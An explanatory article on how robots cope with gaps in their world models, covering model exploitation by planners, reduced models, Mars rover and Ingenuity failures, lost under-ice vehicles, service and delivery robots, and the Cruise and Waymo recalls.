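Suppose the engineers realise that fog matters and add it to the model. They must then estimate the crash risk in fog, but 1,000 recorded passes will include only one foggy pass on average, and there is a 37 percent chance that they include none. If they include exactly one, there is a 70 percent chance that it ended safely, and the engineers would then estimate from the data that passing in fog carries no risk. To get about 100 foggy passes, they would need about 100,000 recordings. Their estimate would then usually fall within five percentage points of the true 30 percent, which is close enough to show that the car should wait.

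A robot trained on recordings of careful, experienced drivers has the least data on the actions those drivers avoid. If they always waited in fog instead of passing, even 100,000 recordings would contain no examples of passing in fog.

Neural networks can fill some gaps by generalising from similar cases, but less reliably the further a case is from their training data. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) show a learned model of a robot's motion that is accurate near its training data and less accurate further away, in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*.

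The usual training objective also gives rare cases little weight. Engineers train the model to minimise its total prediction error over the recorded data, and a situation that makes up a thousandth of that data contributes little to the total. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out that minimising prediction error and maximising reward are different goals, so a model with lower error can still lead to a worse policy. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that because the simulation lemma cannot be made much tighter, better guarantees have to come from changing what the model learns to predict well.

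### Why planners tend to choose underestimated risks

A planner picks the action with the best estimated outcome, and an action is more likely to have the best estimate if the model has underestimated its risk. The model's errors therefore don't cancel out, even if it overestimates some risks and underestimates others.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a robot can choose among ten manoeuvres, each with a true crash risk of 2 percent. The model estimates each risk from 50 recorded attempts at that manoeuvre. Each manoeuvre has a 36 percent chance of showing no crashes in its 50 attempts, which makes its estimated risk zero. The chance that this happens for at least one of the ten is about 99 percent. The planner will therefore almost certainly choose a manoeuvre with an estimated risk of zero, although its true risk is 2 percent.

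The choice adds no risk in this example because all ten manoeuvres are equally risky. But if one of them had a true crash risk of 5 percent, there would still be about an 8 percent chance of seeing no crashes in 50 attempts, and the planner might then choose it over safer ones. This will happen more often as a planner searches more options and has less data on each.

Researchers call this **model exploitation**. *RENEW* (2026) describes it as a policy finding transitions that the model misestimates and using them to achieve high predicted returns that do not carry over to the real environment. The robot does not have to intend this, because searching for the best predicted result is enough to cause it.

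*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the true order is the reverse. The averaged model of the truck scene is exploitable in this sense. It predicts an average cost of 2.029 for always passing and 2.033 for waiting once in every 1,000 passes, but waiting in fog actually lowers the cost to 2.004. The paper proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable when the planner has a large set of policies to choose from, unless the model ranks every pair of policies correctly or all the policies are equally good. The theorem does not establish that a planner will choose a wrongly ranked policy, or that the mistake will raise the cost by much. The reversal in the truck scene is serious only because a crash is so harmful.

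One remedy is to avoid relying on the model where it is uncertain. Frauenknecht and colleagues train several neural networks on different samples of the same data and stop using their predictions where these differ too much. With this method, a small one-wheeled robot learned to race after 11 minutes of real-world practice and substantially outperformed a conventional controller. However, the predictions can differ because a situation is unfamiliar only if the networks' inputs distinguish it from familiar ones. If nothing in the input indicates fog, all the networks will predict the same risk for a foggy pass as for an ordinary one, about 1 percent.

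### Choosing what to leave out

Designers sometimes leave outcomes out of a model on purpose to make planning faster. A **reduced model** keeps only some of the possible outcomes of each action. In the simplest kind, the planner assumes that every action has its most likely outcome and makes a new plan if something else happens. Pineda and Zilberstein report in *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models* that interest in such models grew after this approach did surprisingly well in the first international probabilistic planning competition.

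Replanning takes time, and some places are unsafe to stop in, such as the street beside the sidewalk or the middle of an intersection. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein therefore varied how many outcomes the planner considers. A person first lists features that mark the states where replanning would be risky. The program then samples short random sequences of actions to estimate how likely the robot is to reach such a state. The planner considers every outcome of each action where the estimate is 25 percent or more, and only the most likely outcome elsewhere.

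They compared this mixed model with one that always keeps only the likeliest outcome and one that always keeps two. The tests were simulations of three problems:

- An electric car buys and sells power while parked, using charging records from a US campus. A state is risky if the car can no longer reach the charge its owner needs before departure.
- A car drives round a racetrack on which it sometimes slips, with walls and potholes among the risks.
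- A boat crosses a grid while the wind changes at random.

Each result below is an average over the versions of a problem, with 100 trials per version. Extra cost is relative to the best possible plan, and time saved is relative to planning with the full model.

| Problem | Outcomes the planner considers | Risky states reached without a plan | Extra cost | Planning time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
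| Electric car | Likeliest only | 16.0 | 34% | 40% |
| Electric car | Two | 8.5 | 35% | 25% |
| Electric car | All near risks, otherwise likeliest | 0 | 8% | 30% |
| Racetrack | Likeliest only | 23.6 | 33% | 99% |
| Racetrack | Two | 7.0 | 17% | 80% |
| Racetrack | All near risks, otherwise likeliest | 6.1 | 7% | 97% |
| Sailing | Likeliest only | 38.0 | 68% | 91% |
| Sailing | Two | 20.4 | 34% | 67% |
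| Sailing | All near risks, otherwise likeliest | 4.1 | 4% | 86% |

The mixed model was safer and had lower costs on average in all three problems, and it kept most of the speed advantage. Adding detail everywhere was less effective. In two of the six sailing problems, the planner that considered two outcomes reached more risky states than the one that considered only the most likely outcome. In two of the six racetrack problems, however, the two-outcome model reached fewer risky states than the mixed model.

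This is good evidence that the location of a gap can matter more than how detailed the model is overall. But the method relied on a full model that already contained every outcome and on a person's description of which states were risky, and a robot in the open world may lack both. Its 25 percent threshold also depends only on how likely a risky state is, not on how bad it would be, so the planner would ignore a one-in-1,000 chance of a fatal crash.

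## What has gone wrong on Mars and under water?

A robot on Mars or beneath an ice shelf has to cope with a situation its model doesn't cover before anyone can help. Mars is about 225 million kilometres from Earth on average, so a radio signal takes about twelve and a half minutes to arrive. At that distance, an engineer sees a rover's wheel slipping at least that long after it starts. Deep under an ice shelf, there may be no signal at all.

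Teams on Earth supervise rovers by planning each drive in advance and studying the results afterwards, because nobody can override a rover mid-drive. Distance also makes failures hard to investigate. Engineers know much more about some failures than others, because a stuck rover can photograph its own wheels, while an underwater vehicle that never comes back leaves nothing to examine.

### Sand that looked like firm ground

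On 26 April 2005, NASA's rover Opportunity had covered nearly 40 metres of a planned 90-metre drive when its wheels began to slip. It had reached a ripple of windblown sand about a third of a metre tall and 2.5 metres wide, according to *Opportunity Begins Careful Rollout* (2005). The plan treated the ripple as ground that the rover could drive over, but the sand did not bear the rover's weight. The wheels dug in more than 10 centimetres deep, and the team needed over five weeks of planning, testing and careful driving to get the rover out, as NASA JPL's *Looking Back at 'Purgatory Dune'* (2005) recounts. (JPL is the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs NASA's Mars rovers.)

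Engineers measure this kind of trouble as slip. In *Learning to Drive on Mars*, Chiu, Wilson and colleagues (2026) calculate slip by taking the difference between the rover's position estimated from its wheel turns and its position estimated from its cameras, then dividing by the distance the wheels turned. A slip of 0 means full grip, and a slip of 1 means the wheels are spinning in place. During the escape, Opportunity's wheels turned through about 192 metres before the rover had moved 0.9 metres, a slip of about 0.995. A rover that measured its progress only by its wheels would have recorded those 192 metres as distance travelled.

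Afterwards the drivers made Opportunity stop about every five metres to check how much its wheels were slipping. One of them explained this in SpaceRef and accepted that it slowed the rover down. In October 2005, on a planned 45-metre drive, the first check found more slip than the team allowed, and the rover stopped with its front wheels only 4 to 5 centimetres deep. The team decided to back it out onto rock.

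The checks limited the rover to driving about five metres on a wrong prediction, instead of the rest of the day's route. They did not help anyone predict which ripples were soft, but this kind of repair is useful because it works even if nobody knows what the model lacks, provided the damage builds up slowly enough for the rover to stop in time.

Opportunity's twin, Spirit, fared worse. In the spring of 2009 it was driving towards a hill when it got stuck at a site the team called Troy. Its wheels had broken through a darker layer covering soft soil, according to NASA JPL's *Spirit Close to "Troy," Sol 1871*. (A sol is a Martian day.) The Planetary Society's *Highlights from today's Spirit press briefing* describes this layer as a "duricrust", or hardened crust, over soft sand rich in sulphates. The left wheels were also in a slight depression, which shows up on a map made from Spirit's earlier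 photographs only after the mapmakers subtract the area's general slope.

By early May 2009, Spirit's five working wheels had sunk about halfway into the ground (NASA JPL, *Soft Ground Puts Spirit in Danger Despite Gain in Daily Energy*, 2009). Months of attempts to free the rover failed, and in January 2010 NASA announced that Spirit would no longer be a fully mobile robot (NASA, *Now a Stationary Research Platform*, 2010).

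Both rovers had trouble because their models lacked a state feature, like the robot whose model does not record whether a door opens by pushing or pulling. A camera can measure the shape of the ground, but how much weight the ground will bear depends on what lies beneath the surface. A crust over loose sand can look the same as a crust over rock, even in sharper pictures.

Wheel failures also helped keep Spirit stuck. One of its six wheels had failed about four years earlier, and another failed during the attempts to free it. Scientific American's *Unfree Spirit* reports that the project manager, John Callas, said having only four working wheels had hindered the effort. The gap in the model therefore better explains how Spirit got into the sand than why it never got out.

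### A helicopter over featureless ground

The small helicopter Ingenuity was the first aircraft to fly on another planet. Engineers designed it for up to five test flights over 30 days, but it flew 72 times in almost three years. NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) explains that a downward-pointing camera tracked features on the ground, and the software used them to estimate how fast the helicopter was moving. The designers assumed that the ground would be flat and pebbly, with plenty of texture to track.

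That was true for the first five flights, but by its last flight, on 18 January 2024, Ingenuity had reached an area of steep sand ripples with few visible features. It was meant to make a short vertical hop to check its systems and photograph the area. It climbed to 12 metres, hovered, took its pictures and started down after 19 seconds. About a second later, the navigation system could not find enough features to track. Within 32 seconds of take-off, the helicopter was on the ground and had stopped transmitting.

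Photographs taken later indicate that the Mars helicopter Ingenuity was moving sideways too fast when it touched down. In the most likely scenario, it hit the slope of a sand ripple and tipped over so quickly that the forces snapped all four rotor blades about a third of the way from the tip.

The flight lasted about half a minute, so nobody on Earth could have helped. The Ingenuity helicopter also lacked a good fallback state. A rover that loses track of its position can stop where it is, but a helicopter has to land, and to land safely Ingenuity needed the velocity estimate that had just become unreliable.

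The investigators were not certain of the cause. Håvard Grip, Ingenuity's first pilot, said that several scenarios fitted the data and that a lack of surface texture was the most likely one. SpaceNews reports that he also said steep local slopes may have contributed. Even so, the case is a fairly clear example of a robot leaving the conditions it was designed for. It differs from the soft sand because the engineers already knew about the assumption, having designed the helicopter for flat, textured ground. They then flew it far beyond its original mission, which was a reasonable risk with a machine that had already made fourteen times as many flights as planned.

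Ingenuity could not fly again, so the team could not correct the fault on the helicopter itself. JPL expects the findings to help future Mars helicopters and has been studying a much larger one called Chopper.

### How much of its driving does Perseverance do?

Despite these failures, Mars rovers have driven long distances successfully. On 11 October 2026, Perseverance broke Opportunity's record for the longest distance driven on another world (NASA, 2026). Its odometer read 45.22 kilometres, according to collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026). It took five and a half years to drive that far, while Opportunity took almost fifteen. Perseverance drove more than 90 percent of the distance with AutoNav, its onboard navigation system, compared with about 5 percent for the earlier version on Spirit and Opportunity.

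AutoNav uses pairs of camera images to build a height map of the ground ahead, then picks a path that avoids large rocks and steep slopes. Unlike the older rovers, Perseverance can do this while it is moving. Its longest drive without human review was 699.9 metres, as reported in NASA JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA’s Perseverance Do More Science on Mars*, and it has covered up to 412 metres in a day.

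The widely quoted figure of 90 percent probably combines two driving modes. Over roughly the first 30 kilometres, Perseverance drove about 75 percent of the way in the mode in which it steers around hazards by itself, and another 15 percent in a mode that maps the ground without steering around hazards. *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar figure, 88 percent of the first 17.7 kilometres, but describes it as the distance that AutoNav "evaluated". Even 75 percent is far more than any earlier rover achieved.

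AutoNav also does not detect sand. According to NASA's *First Multiple-Sol Drive*, human planners mark sandy areas on the rover's map as keep-out zones. The rover's estimate of its position becomes less certain the farther it drives, so it enlarges every zone by the distance that the estimate might be off. For example, if two zones are 40 metres apart and the rover's position is uncertain by 15 metres, the safe corridor between them shrinks to 10 metres. On a long drive, AutoNav may then have trouble finding any way through. Each time the team sends new instructions, it also works out the rover's exact position, which resets the uncertainty to zero.

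One of Perseverance's longest early drives is an example of this division of labour. Near the end of the rover's first year on Mars, the team planned three sols of driving in a single day on Earth, and the rover covered 509.75 metres with no further instructions. The planners had to prepare each sol's route without knowing exactly where the previous one would end. Newer software lets the rover check its position against orbital maps during a drive, so it should need less of this help from planners.

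Perseverance's record is strong evidence that a robot can travel a long way on an approximate model, but people supply one of the features the model lacks. The 90 percent figure is the share of the driving that the rover handled, and it doesn't show how much of the hazard information came from the rover's own sensors.

### Learning to recognise slippery ground

Chiu and colleagues, who include JPL engineers, have tried to add the missing feature by training a neural network to predict slip from images. Their data from Perseverance covers about 500 sols, 45 kilometres of driving and 43,000 images. It pairs images of each stretch of ground with a record of how the rover moved across it.

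Planners and AutoNav keep Perseverance off ground that looks dangerous, so it has rarely slipped badly and there are few examples of severe slipping to train on. Collecting more would mean driving a rover that nobody can repair onto unsafe terrain. Chiu and colleagues therefore trained most of the network to rank patches of ground by how much the rover slipped on them, instead of predicting the exact amount of slip from the start. They also used rocks and sand ripples that the rover had avoided as examples of ground unlike the ground it drove on.

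A final stage estimates a low, a middle and a high value for the slip on each patch. The patch's score is the larger of the middle value and the gap between the high and low values. If the middle estimate is 0.1 but the range runs from 0.05 to 0.60, the score is 0.55, and the planner treats the patch as risky. The rover therefore avoids ground where the predicted slip is high and ground where the prediction is uncertain.

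The network scored 0.874 on Martian data held out for testing, compared with 0.816 for the best earlier method. The score is a standard measure of how well a classifier separates good cases from bad ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers also connected the network to the rover's navigation software on a test vehicle on Earth, with a separate computer doing the heavy calculation. The network still cannot distinguish a crust over soft sand from one over firm ground if the two look the same in the images.

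### Routes planned by a generative AI model

AutoNav steers around nearby obstacles but cannot plan very far ahead. Human planners have normally chosen the overall route by placing waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance instead followed waypoints from Anthropic's Claude, a generative AI model (NASA JPL, *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, 2026). These were the first drives on another world planned by an AI model.

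Engineers gave the model data and guidance from their years of driving the rover. The model then analysed orbital images and slope measurements, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and laid out a continuous path. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, the model built the path from ten-metre segments, revised it over several rounds and wrote the commands in the rover's command language.

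Before sending the commands to Perseverance, the engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover, which tracked more than 500,000 variables, to check that they were compatible with the flight software and to look for hazards. The rover drivers also reviewed the route and made minor changes. Images taken from the ground, which the model had not received, showed more clearly the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor, and the drivers divided that part of the route more finely. Perseverance then drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second.

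JPL describes a route made "without the input of human route planners" from the same imagery and data they use. Anthropic's account is less sweeping and mentions both the changes to the route and the missing images. The difference matters because sand ripples are the kind of hazard that trapped Opportunity. According to Anthropic, the drivers refined the route there because they had better information, not because the simulation had shown a problem. A simulator can predict trouble only from the terrain data that engineers give it.

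Both drives succeeded, but two are too few to show how the method handles rare situations. A planner that failed on one drive in ten would still complete two in a row 81 percent of the time. The more immediate benefit may be faster planning. Anthropic, which sells the model, reports that JPL's engineers expect it to halve their route-planning time.

### Out of contact under the ice

Autonomous underwater vehicles (AUVs) work closer to us than Mars rovers but can be harder to contact. Seawater absorbs the signals of navigation satellites and ordinary radio links within a very short distance of the surface, so a submerged vehicle can use neither. Sound travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second, but an acoustic link carries little data and works only over a limited range.

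In open water this is usually enough. A ship can follow an AUV by sound and exchange short messages with it. Marine Technology News' *Exploring Under The ice (& Keeping your AUV in one piece)* describes the surface as a place of safety. Designers make an AUV slightly buoyant and fit it with weights that it can drop in an emergency, so that it floats up. At the surface it can get a satellite position and call for help, and a ship can collect it.

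A vehicle that travels far enough under an ice shelf loses contact with the ship and has to estimate its position from its own speed and heading, so its errors add up. A constant heading error of one degree, for example, would put it about 260 metres off course after 15 kilometres. The usual fallback is to drop its weights and float up. In open water this leaves the vehicle in what Zilberstein calls a live state, but under an ice shelf it leads to a dead end, because the vehicle comes up against the underside of the ice and stays there until its battery runs out.

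Britain's National Oceanography Centre lost its vehicle Autosub2 in these conditions on 16 February 2005. It disappeared beneath 250 metres of ice, some 15 kilometres from the seaward edge of the Fimbul ice shelf in Antarctica (Griffiths and Trembanis, 2007). The official inquiry attributed the loss to a technical failure on the vehicle. According to Strutt's *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen* (2006), the inquiry board could not identify the actual cause because nobody could recover Autosub2 and examine it. The board could only estimate how likely different failures were to have caused the loss, and its estimates did not single out one explanation.

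Autosub2 is therefore not a proven case of a gap in a robot's model. The finding of a technical failure points, if anything, to the hardware. The case does show that a vehicle has little margin for any fault when it cannot surface.

### Estimating the chance of losing a vehicle

The inquiry recommended that the operators develop a way of managing risk and analyse their vehicles' reliability before future expeditions. They soon needed to do this, because scientists had funding to send the next vehicle, Autosub3, under another Antarctic ice shelf. Operators cannot estimate the danger from past losses alone, because they have very few vehicles and hope to lose none.

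Brito, Griffiths and Challenor (2010), in *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments*, used Autosub3's record of smaller faults instead. They asked eight specialists to judge how likely each of 63 past faults and incidents would be to lead to the loss of the vehicle. That likelihood depends heavily on the environment. If a fault forces the vehicle to surface, its operators may lose a day's work in open water, but they may lose the vehicle itself under an ice shelf.

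The researchers then combined these judgements with the distance at which each fault occurred. Their calculation adapts a method that medical researchers use to estimate how long patients survive, and works roughly as follows:

S(x) = Π (1 − pᵢ / nᵢ)

Here S(x) is the estimated chance that the vehicle survives a mission of distance x. The product runs over every fault that occurred before that distance. For each fault, pᵢ is the experts' probability that it would cause a loss, and nᵢ is the number of past missions that reached the distance at which the fault occurred.

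Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 missions reached 10 kilometres and one had a fault there, and that five missions reached 40 kilometres and one had a fault there. The experts give each fault a 30 percent chance of causing a loss under ice. The first fault multiplies the estimated chance of survival by 1 − 0.3/20, or 0.985, and the second by 1 − 0.3/5, or 0.94. The vehicle's chance of surviving a mission a little longer than 40 kilometres is therefore about 93 percent, and its chance of surviving six such missions is about 63 percent.

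Although the experts consider the two faults equally dangerous, the second counts for four times as much as the first because so few missions had gone that far. Under an ice shelf, scientists most want long missions, which have the least data. Short test dives in safe water add little information about what happens after 40 kilometres.

The operators used this approach when deciding whether to send Autosub3 under Antarctica's Pine Island Glacier in 2009. *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3* (Brito and Griffiths, 2009) analyses that expedition. The vehicle came back, but this is weak evidence that the estimate was right, since a vehicle with a one-in-three chance of being lost would still usually survive. The method later supported a decision to send it there again.

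The approach is very useful because it gives operators a figure to discuss before they risk an expensive machine. However, *Fuzzy System Dynamics Risk Analysis (FuSDRA) of Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations* criticises existing methods for concentrating on technical faults and neglecting human and organisational influences. A more basic problem is that the list contains only faults that have already happened. Experts can judge how dangerous a known fault would be under ice, but an unfamiliar shape in the ice, or a current nobody has measured, may never have caused a fault for them to judge.

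### The loss of Ran

The University of Gothenburg's AUV, Ran, disappeared beneath Thwaites Glacier in Antarctica in January 2024. The seven-metre vehicle was one of only three of its kind used for research worldwide, according to the university's *Underwater vehicle gone missing under a glacier*. The team had taken it to Thwaites once before, and it had already completed several successful dives that month.

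On the last planned dive, Ran travelled a long way under the ice and then failed to appear at the programmed meeting point. *Underwater Droid AUV Ran Has Gone Missing Under An Antarctic Glacier* (2024) recounts that the expedition's icebreaker, Araon, broke off its journey home, and crews searched with acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones. They found nothing. Al-Sibai's *Submersible Disappears While Exploring Under Doomsday Glacier* includes the quote, "All we know is that something unexpected happened under the ice."

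A gap in Ran's model could have caused its loss, for example if its software handled an obstacle badly, but a leak or a failed battery could equally have caused it. Nobody has established which did, so Ran, like Autosub2, cannot count as evidence that an incomplete model led to a loss.

The operators also could not correct a fault they had not identified. But they had insured the vehicle, and the payout and a donation are funding a replacement from the Norwegian manufacturer Kongsberg. Delivery is expected in the winter of 2026–27, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way*.

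## What has gone wrong with service robots and self-driving cars?

Robots in offices and care homes and on city streets usually have people nearby. They also make enough trips that their operators can count failures instead of reconstructing a single loss. But the counts are hard to compare because each operator decides what to count as a failure.

### A thousand kilometres of corridors

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built the CoBots, four robots on wheels, to escort visitors and carry things around office buildings. *The 1,000-km Challenge* (Biswas and Veloso, 2016) reports that the robots covered 1,006.1 kilometres in 1,279.5 hours, over 3,199 runs, between May 2011 and November 2014.

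They measured reliability by how often an operator had to correct a robot's estimate of its own position. Of the runs, 3,003 (94 percent) needed no correction, 176 needed one, 14 needed two and six needed three, for a total of 222 corrections. This count excludes other kinds of help, such as when the robots, which have no arms, ask passers-by for help with elevators.

People caused many of these failures. More than 80 percent of the corrections came within the first 500 metres of a run, largely because the operator had entered the wrong starting position. When a robot needed a second correction, it usually came within 500 metres of the first. Biswas and Veloso think this is because even the operator often found it hard to give the robot its correct position.

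Other failures came from the map. The researchers made it from the buildings' blueprints and left out tables and chairs because furniture moves. Such a map works well in a corridor with visible walls, but on one floor, furniture hid the walls and accounted for most of what the sensors detected. The robots there travelled only 0.62 kilometres on average between corrections.

In February 2014 the researchers switched to software that uses objects missing from the map. A robot can't use an unmapped chair to work out where it is in the building, but as long as the chair stays still, the robot can use it to measure how far it has moved since first detecting the chair. The average distance between corrections rose to 4.42 kilometres on the difficult floor, and from 4.79 to 8.13 kilometres across all the floors they compared. The software coped better, even though the map was no more complete than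 before, because its designers knew what kind of object the map left out.

The CoBots' route planner assumed that only people could block a corridor, so a robot that found its way blocked would stop and ask to be excused instead of looking for another route. One day somebody blocked a corridor with cardboard boxes, presumably because of the robots' noise. The robot stopped and emailed the researchers, who have since limited the robots' speed past the office there to make them quieter. If noise was the reason, it was a negative side effect of the kind Saisubramanian and colleagues describe. So were the tracks that the robots wore into several carpets by always taking exactly the same path.

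Neither gap was dangerous. Bright sunlight also made the sensors report obstacles that weren't there, and again the robots stopped. At walking pace in a corridor, stopping is nearly always a safe fallback, so a gap in the model mostly causes delays.

### Weeks without an engineer

The European STRANDS project aimed to keep robots running for weeks at a time. Its robots patrolled an office in England for a security company and guided visitors in a care home in Vienna. Over four deployments in 2014 and 2015, they ran for 104 days and covered 116 kilometres (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016, *The STRANDS Project*). The longest of their 43 continuous runs lasted 28 days, while CoBot runs averaged 23 minutes.

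A run ended when the robot could not recover from a failure, or when it needed unplanned help from an expert. In 2014 most runs ended because the project's own software crashed or froze, and none lasted much longer than seven days. There were only seven runs in 2015. Two ended because of bugs in the project's software, four because of faults in other software or hardware, and one because a decorator switched the robot off.

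Of the seven, only the decorator looks like an open-world surprise. Ordinary engineering faults ended more of the STRANDS runs, so these endings are weak evidence that incomplete models are the main obstacle to long deployments.

The picture changes if we look at what happened during the runs. When a robot got stuck, its software worked through a list of remedies. Hawes and colleagues counted a remedy as successful if no other failure followed within a minute or a metre of travel. These are the totals for 2015:

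| Problem | Remedies | Successful | Unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something pressed the bumper | Ask someone nearby to push the robot clear | 177 | 148 |
| No path found | Wait and retry, reverse, or ask for help | 707 | 993 |
| Stuck on carpet | Command higher motor speeds | 16 | 247 |

A single problem could cause many failed recovery attempts, so the 900 successful ones better indicate how often the robots got stuck. The robots travelled 67.7 kilometres that year and made one successful recovery every 75 metres on average. A robot could therefore run for 28 days without expert help and still get stuck several times an hour when busy, sometimes until a passer-by pushed it free.

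About 94 percent of attempts to get off a carpet failed. This suggests a problem that retrying doesn't fix, like the faulty gripper in Nguyen and colleagues' example.

Hawes and colleagues consider it impossible to anticipate every situation a service robot will meet. Their robots instead recorded how long each stretch of a route took and whether they got through it, and the planner then favoured routes that had worked. This helps with a doorway that causes trouble every week, but not with a problem the robot has never encountered.

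A robot's apparent reliability also depends on whether interventions are counted against total deployment time or only time spent working. *AutoInspect* (2024) describes a walking robot that inspected an industrial site and needed 25 interventions, 12 of them minor. The 13 more serious ones came an average of 78 hours apart. But the robot spent only 13 hours on missions and walked 13.6 kilometres in that time, so these interventions amount to about one per hour of missions, or one per kilometre. Several came from a bug that appeared only after long operation, when heat had slowed the processor, so a short test might have missed it.

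### What does 99.2 percent mean on a pavement?

Delivery robots now produce far more data than these research projects did. In December 2026 the South Korean company Woowa Brothers announced that its Baemin robots, which deliver groceries in Seoul's Gangnam district, had driven 99.2 percent of their distance without human intervention. Lee (2026) reports in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* that more than 20 robots drive over 7,000 kilometres a month. They have driven more than 40,000 kilometres in total, according to Byun (2026) in South Korea's Electronic Times. That is about forty times the distance the CoBots covered.

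This figure comes from a company announcement, not a study. It is also a share of distance, while Lee's headline refers to journeys, and the two can differ greatly. On a 2.5-kilometre trip, 0.8 percent is 20 metres, roughly the width of a large road. A robot that needed a person to drive it across one such road on every trip would travel 99.2 percent of the distance by itself but complete no journey without help.

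At 7,000 kilometres a month, 0.8 percent is about 56 kilometres. That would be 2,800 interventions a month if each lasted 20 metres, or 280 if each lasted 200 metres. The announcement gives no total, but it reports that interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their initial level and that one operator can now oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three. These are better signs of progress than the 99.2 percent, because one person could not look after 20 robots that constantly needed help.

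The company also looks for gaps in its robots' maps and sensing before they cause trouble. It uses data from the robots' daily deliveries to update their maps with roadworks and other changes. Kim Byung-oh, the head of its robotics lab, told the Korean news site iNews24 (Jeon, 2026) that earlier robots had a small blind spot directly behind them. It had caused no major problem because the robots mostly drive forwards, but the new model has a rear camera to help it deal with unfamiliar situations.

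A widely viewed video shows a delivery robot from the American company Serve Robotics repeatedly bumping into a man's mobility scooter in Los Angeles. According to the company's explanation, reported in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026), the robot's safety system predicts what pedestrians intend to do so that it can give way to them, but in this case it put the robot in the man's path. When such a prediction is wrong, a robot that moves to give way can block the pedestrian instead.

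Rojas also cites researchers who saw seven pedestrians push stuck delivery robots in online videos. A company that counts only remote interventions would miss this kind of help, and the STRANDS robots' run times did not reflect it either.

### The Cruise car that pulled over

A car is much heavier and faster than a delivery robot, so the same kinds of error can do much more harm. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but also hit her. It stopped, then moved again to pull over, dragging her underneath for about six metres at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

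Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm's report, published in January 2024, includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, which found that the software had classified the collision as an impact to the side of the car. The car was programmed to respond to such an impact by getting out of traffic. One of the side cameras showed the pedestrian's legs, but the software did not keep tracking her and had no record that anyone was under the car. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that an impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating.

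Pulling over is usually better than blocking a lane after a scrape along the door, but it is about the worst thing the car can do when a person is underneath it. The software treated these two situations as the same, much as the robot in Basich and colleagues' example does with push doors and pull doors. In the car's case, though, the cameras had recorded evidence that could have distinguished the two situations.

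In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. In its filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, Cruise estimated that without the fix, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. California had already suspended the company's permits for driverless cars, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

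### Floods and closed freeways

Waymo runs the largest American robotaxi service. In May 2026 it recalled the software in 3,791 cars because they might drive onto flooded roads, and it changed the scope of its operations while engineers worked on a permanent remedy (NHTSA, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, 2026). According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road might detect a lane that was possibly too flooded to cross and slow down, but not stop. Better flood detection alone would not have solved this, because the car's model already represented the flooding and its policy assigned the wrong action to it.

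The trouble with roadworks lasted longer:

- **April.** On the 11th and 19th, there were six events in Phoenix in which Waymo cars drove past signs closing a ramp and entered freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes these zones as "pre-planned".
- **May.** After further incidents on the 18th, Waymo restricted its freeway driving.
- **June.** Waymo recalled the software in 3,871 cars. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* puts the number of incidents by then at more than a dozen. On the 16th the company began updating the software to detect construction zones and avoid entering them, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026).
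- **Autumn.** Three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.
- **November.** On the 11th, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The order became public on the 17th, and Waymo paused its freeway rides across the country.

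Quartz (2026) gives two causes for the failures behind the June recall. In some cases the software did not detect the closure signs. In others, it gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the road. The first error is about the state of the road, and the second is about how bad each outcome would be. The second can send a car into a closure even when the software has detected the signs, because the software puts swerving away from another hazard ahead of staying out of the closure.

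The DMV called the repeated incursions an imminent hazard to public safety because these zones contain workers and equipment. It also pointed out that the incursions had continued after the earlier restriction and fixes (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026). Waymo told Fortune in November that the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

Waymo offered freeway rides in five of its operating areas before it paused them (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). Its cars still drive on ordinary streets, and it is still testing on freeways with trained specialists on board (EconoTimes, *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction*, 2026).

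### Rare for one car, routine for a fleet

Suppose a situation occurs once every million miles. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet it about once in 83 years, so most drivers never would. Now suppose each of the 3,871 cars in Waymo's June recall drives 50,000 miles a year. Together they would cover about 194 million miles a year and meet the situation roughly every two days.

If the same fleet had this software fault, it would have between two and 19 collisions a year of the kind that Cruise estimated would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. An event can therefore be extremely rare for any one car even though the company should expect it every year.

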